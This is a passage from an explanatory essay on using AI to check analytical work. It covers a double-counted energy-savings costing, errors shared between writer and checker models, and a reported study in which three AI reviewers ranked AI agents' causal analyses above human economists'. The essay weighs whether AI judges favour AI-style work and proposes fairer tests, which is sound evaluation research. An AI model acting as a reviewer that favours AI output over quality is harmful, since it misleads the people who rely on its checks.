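The last row reflects a choice about what to count. Some tenants will keep their homes warmer instead of spending less, and warmer homes may improve their health. If the council removes the double-counted gas and adds £10 million a year for better health, the benefits return to £30 million a year and the payback time to 13 years.

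A program would get the same answer for the original costing and the new one. The original is wrong because it counts the same pounds twice, but the new one could be right if a payback time should include health and £10 million is a fair value for it. A model can set out the arguments and show that leaving health out raises the payback time to 20 years. No experiment or database can settle whether to include health, because that depends on what the council wants the programme to achieve.

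Udell proposes a similar division of work for scientific papers. Machines run the checks and report discrepancies with a level of certainty, while people decide how serious a problem is and whether to publish. Calculation and judgment aren't always easy to separate. A spreadsheet that reruns perfectly can still contain a choice about which benefits to include that is easy to miss, so the analyst needs a list of those choices as well as a list of calculations.

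### Do AI checkers favour AI work?

These methods work less well if the model that checks a document makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. If a model writes 100 wrong claims, a checker with 60% recall should miss 40 of them. But if half of the errors come from a confusion that both models share, such as mistaking cement for concrete in an estimate, the checker misses all 50 of these and 20 of the others, so 70 wrong claims remain. An office that had measured the checker's recall only on human errors might not expect this.

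Models don't all miss the same errors. The best system in Litvak's test found 71 of the 100 planted errors, but all the systems together found 93. A second model from a different company can therefore catch errors that the first misses, but it will also add its own false alarms.

A second risk is that AI checkers rank AI work higher for reasons unrelated to its quality. *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes results from a 2026 study by Serafin Grundl. AI agents and human economists did the same causal analyses, which estimate how much one thing changes another. Three AI models then reviewed the code and write-ups. In each of 300 comparisons, a reviewer ranked one human submission against three from AI agents.

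All three reviewers produced the same average ranking:

1. GPT-5.4
2. GPT-5.3-Codex
3. Claude Opus 4.6
4. Human researchers

The simplest form of favouritism, each model preferring its own work, doesn't explain this. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the reviewers, ranked both OpenAI models above itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no submission in the contest, gave the same order as the other reviewers.

This could be because AI models all prefer tidy code, full explanations and conventional methods, which other AI models tend to supply. In the machine-learning test described earlier, models similarly chose flawed experiment plans because the plans were more specific or closer to common practice. If Grundl's reviewers had the same preferences, an economist with a sound but unusual analysis and a terse write-up would lose to a polished AI submission with a structural error.

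The AI submissions may also have been better. The typical estimates from people and AI were similar, but people produced more extreme ones. Some of those could be coding mistakes or poor choices of method, which a good reviewer should mark down. Marginal Revolution suggests that the AI systems may have hallucinated less than the people did. That interpretation is reasonable and fits the agreement between three reviewers from different companies, but the agreement would fit equally well if the reviewers shared the same taste.

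The spread of the estimates doesn't show whether they are correct. An extreme estimate isn't necessarily wrong, because economists can defensibly choose different comparison groups or control variables and reach different results. A narrow spread doesn't show that the AI agents were right either, since they might all have made the same questionable choice.

A fairer contest would use invented data with a known true effect, so researchers could see whose estimates were closest. They could also have one model rewrite every submission in the same style, remove any sign of who produced it, and ask both human economists and AI models to rank the results. If the economists also ranked the AI work first, favouritism by the AI judges would be a much less likely explanation.

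Planted errors would test the reviewers more directly. A researcher could put the same mistake into a human submission and an AI one, then see whether the reviewers were equally likely to notice it in each. A ranking only compares the submissions with each other, so one would still come first even if all four counted the gas savings twice.
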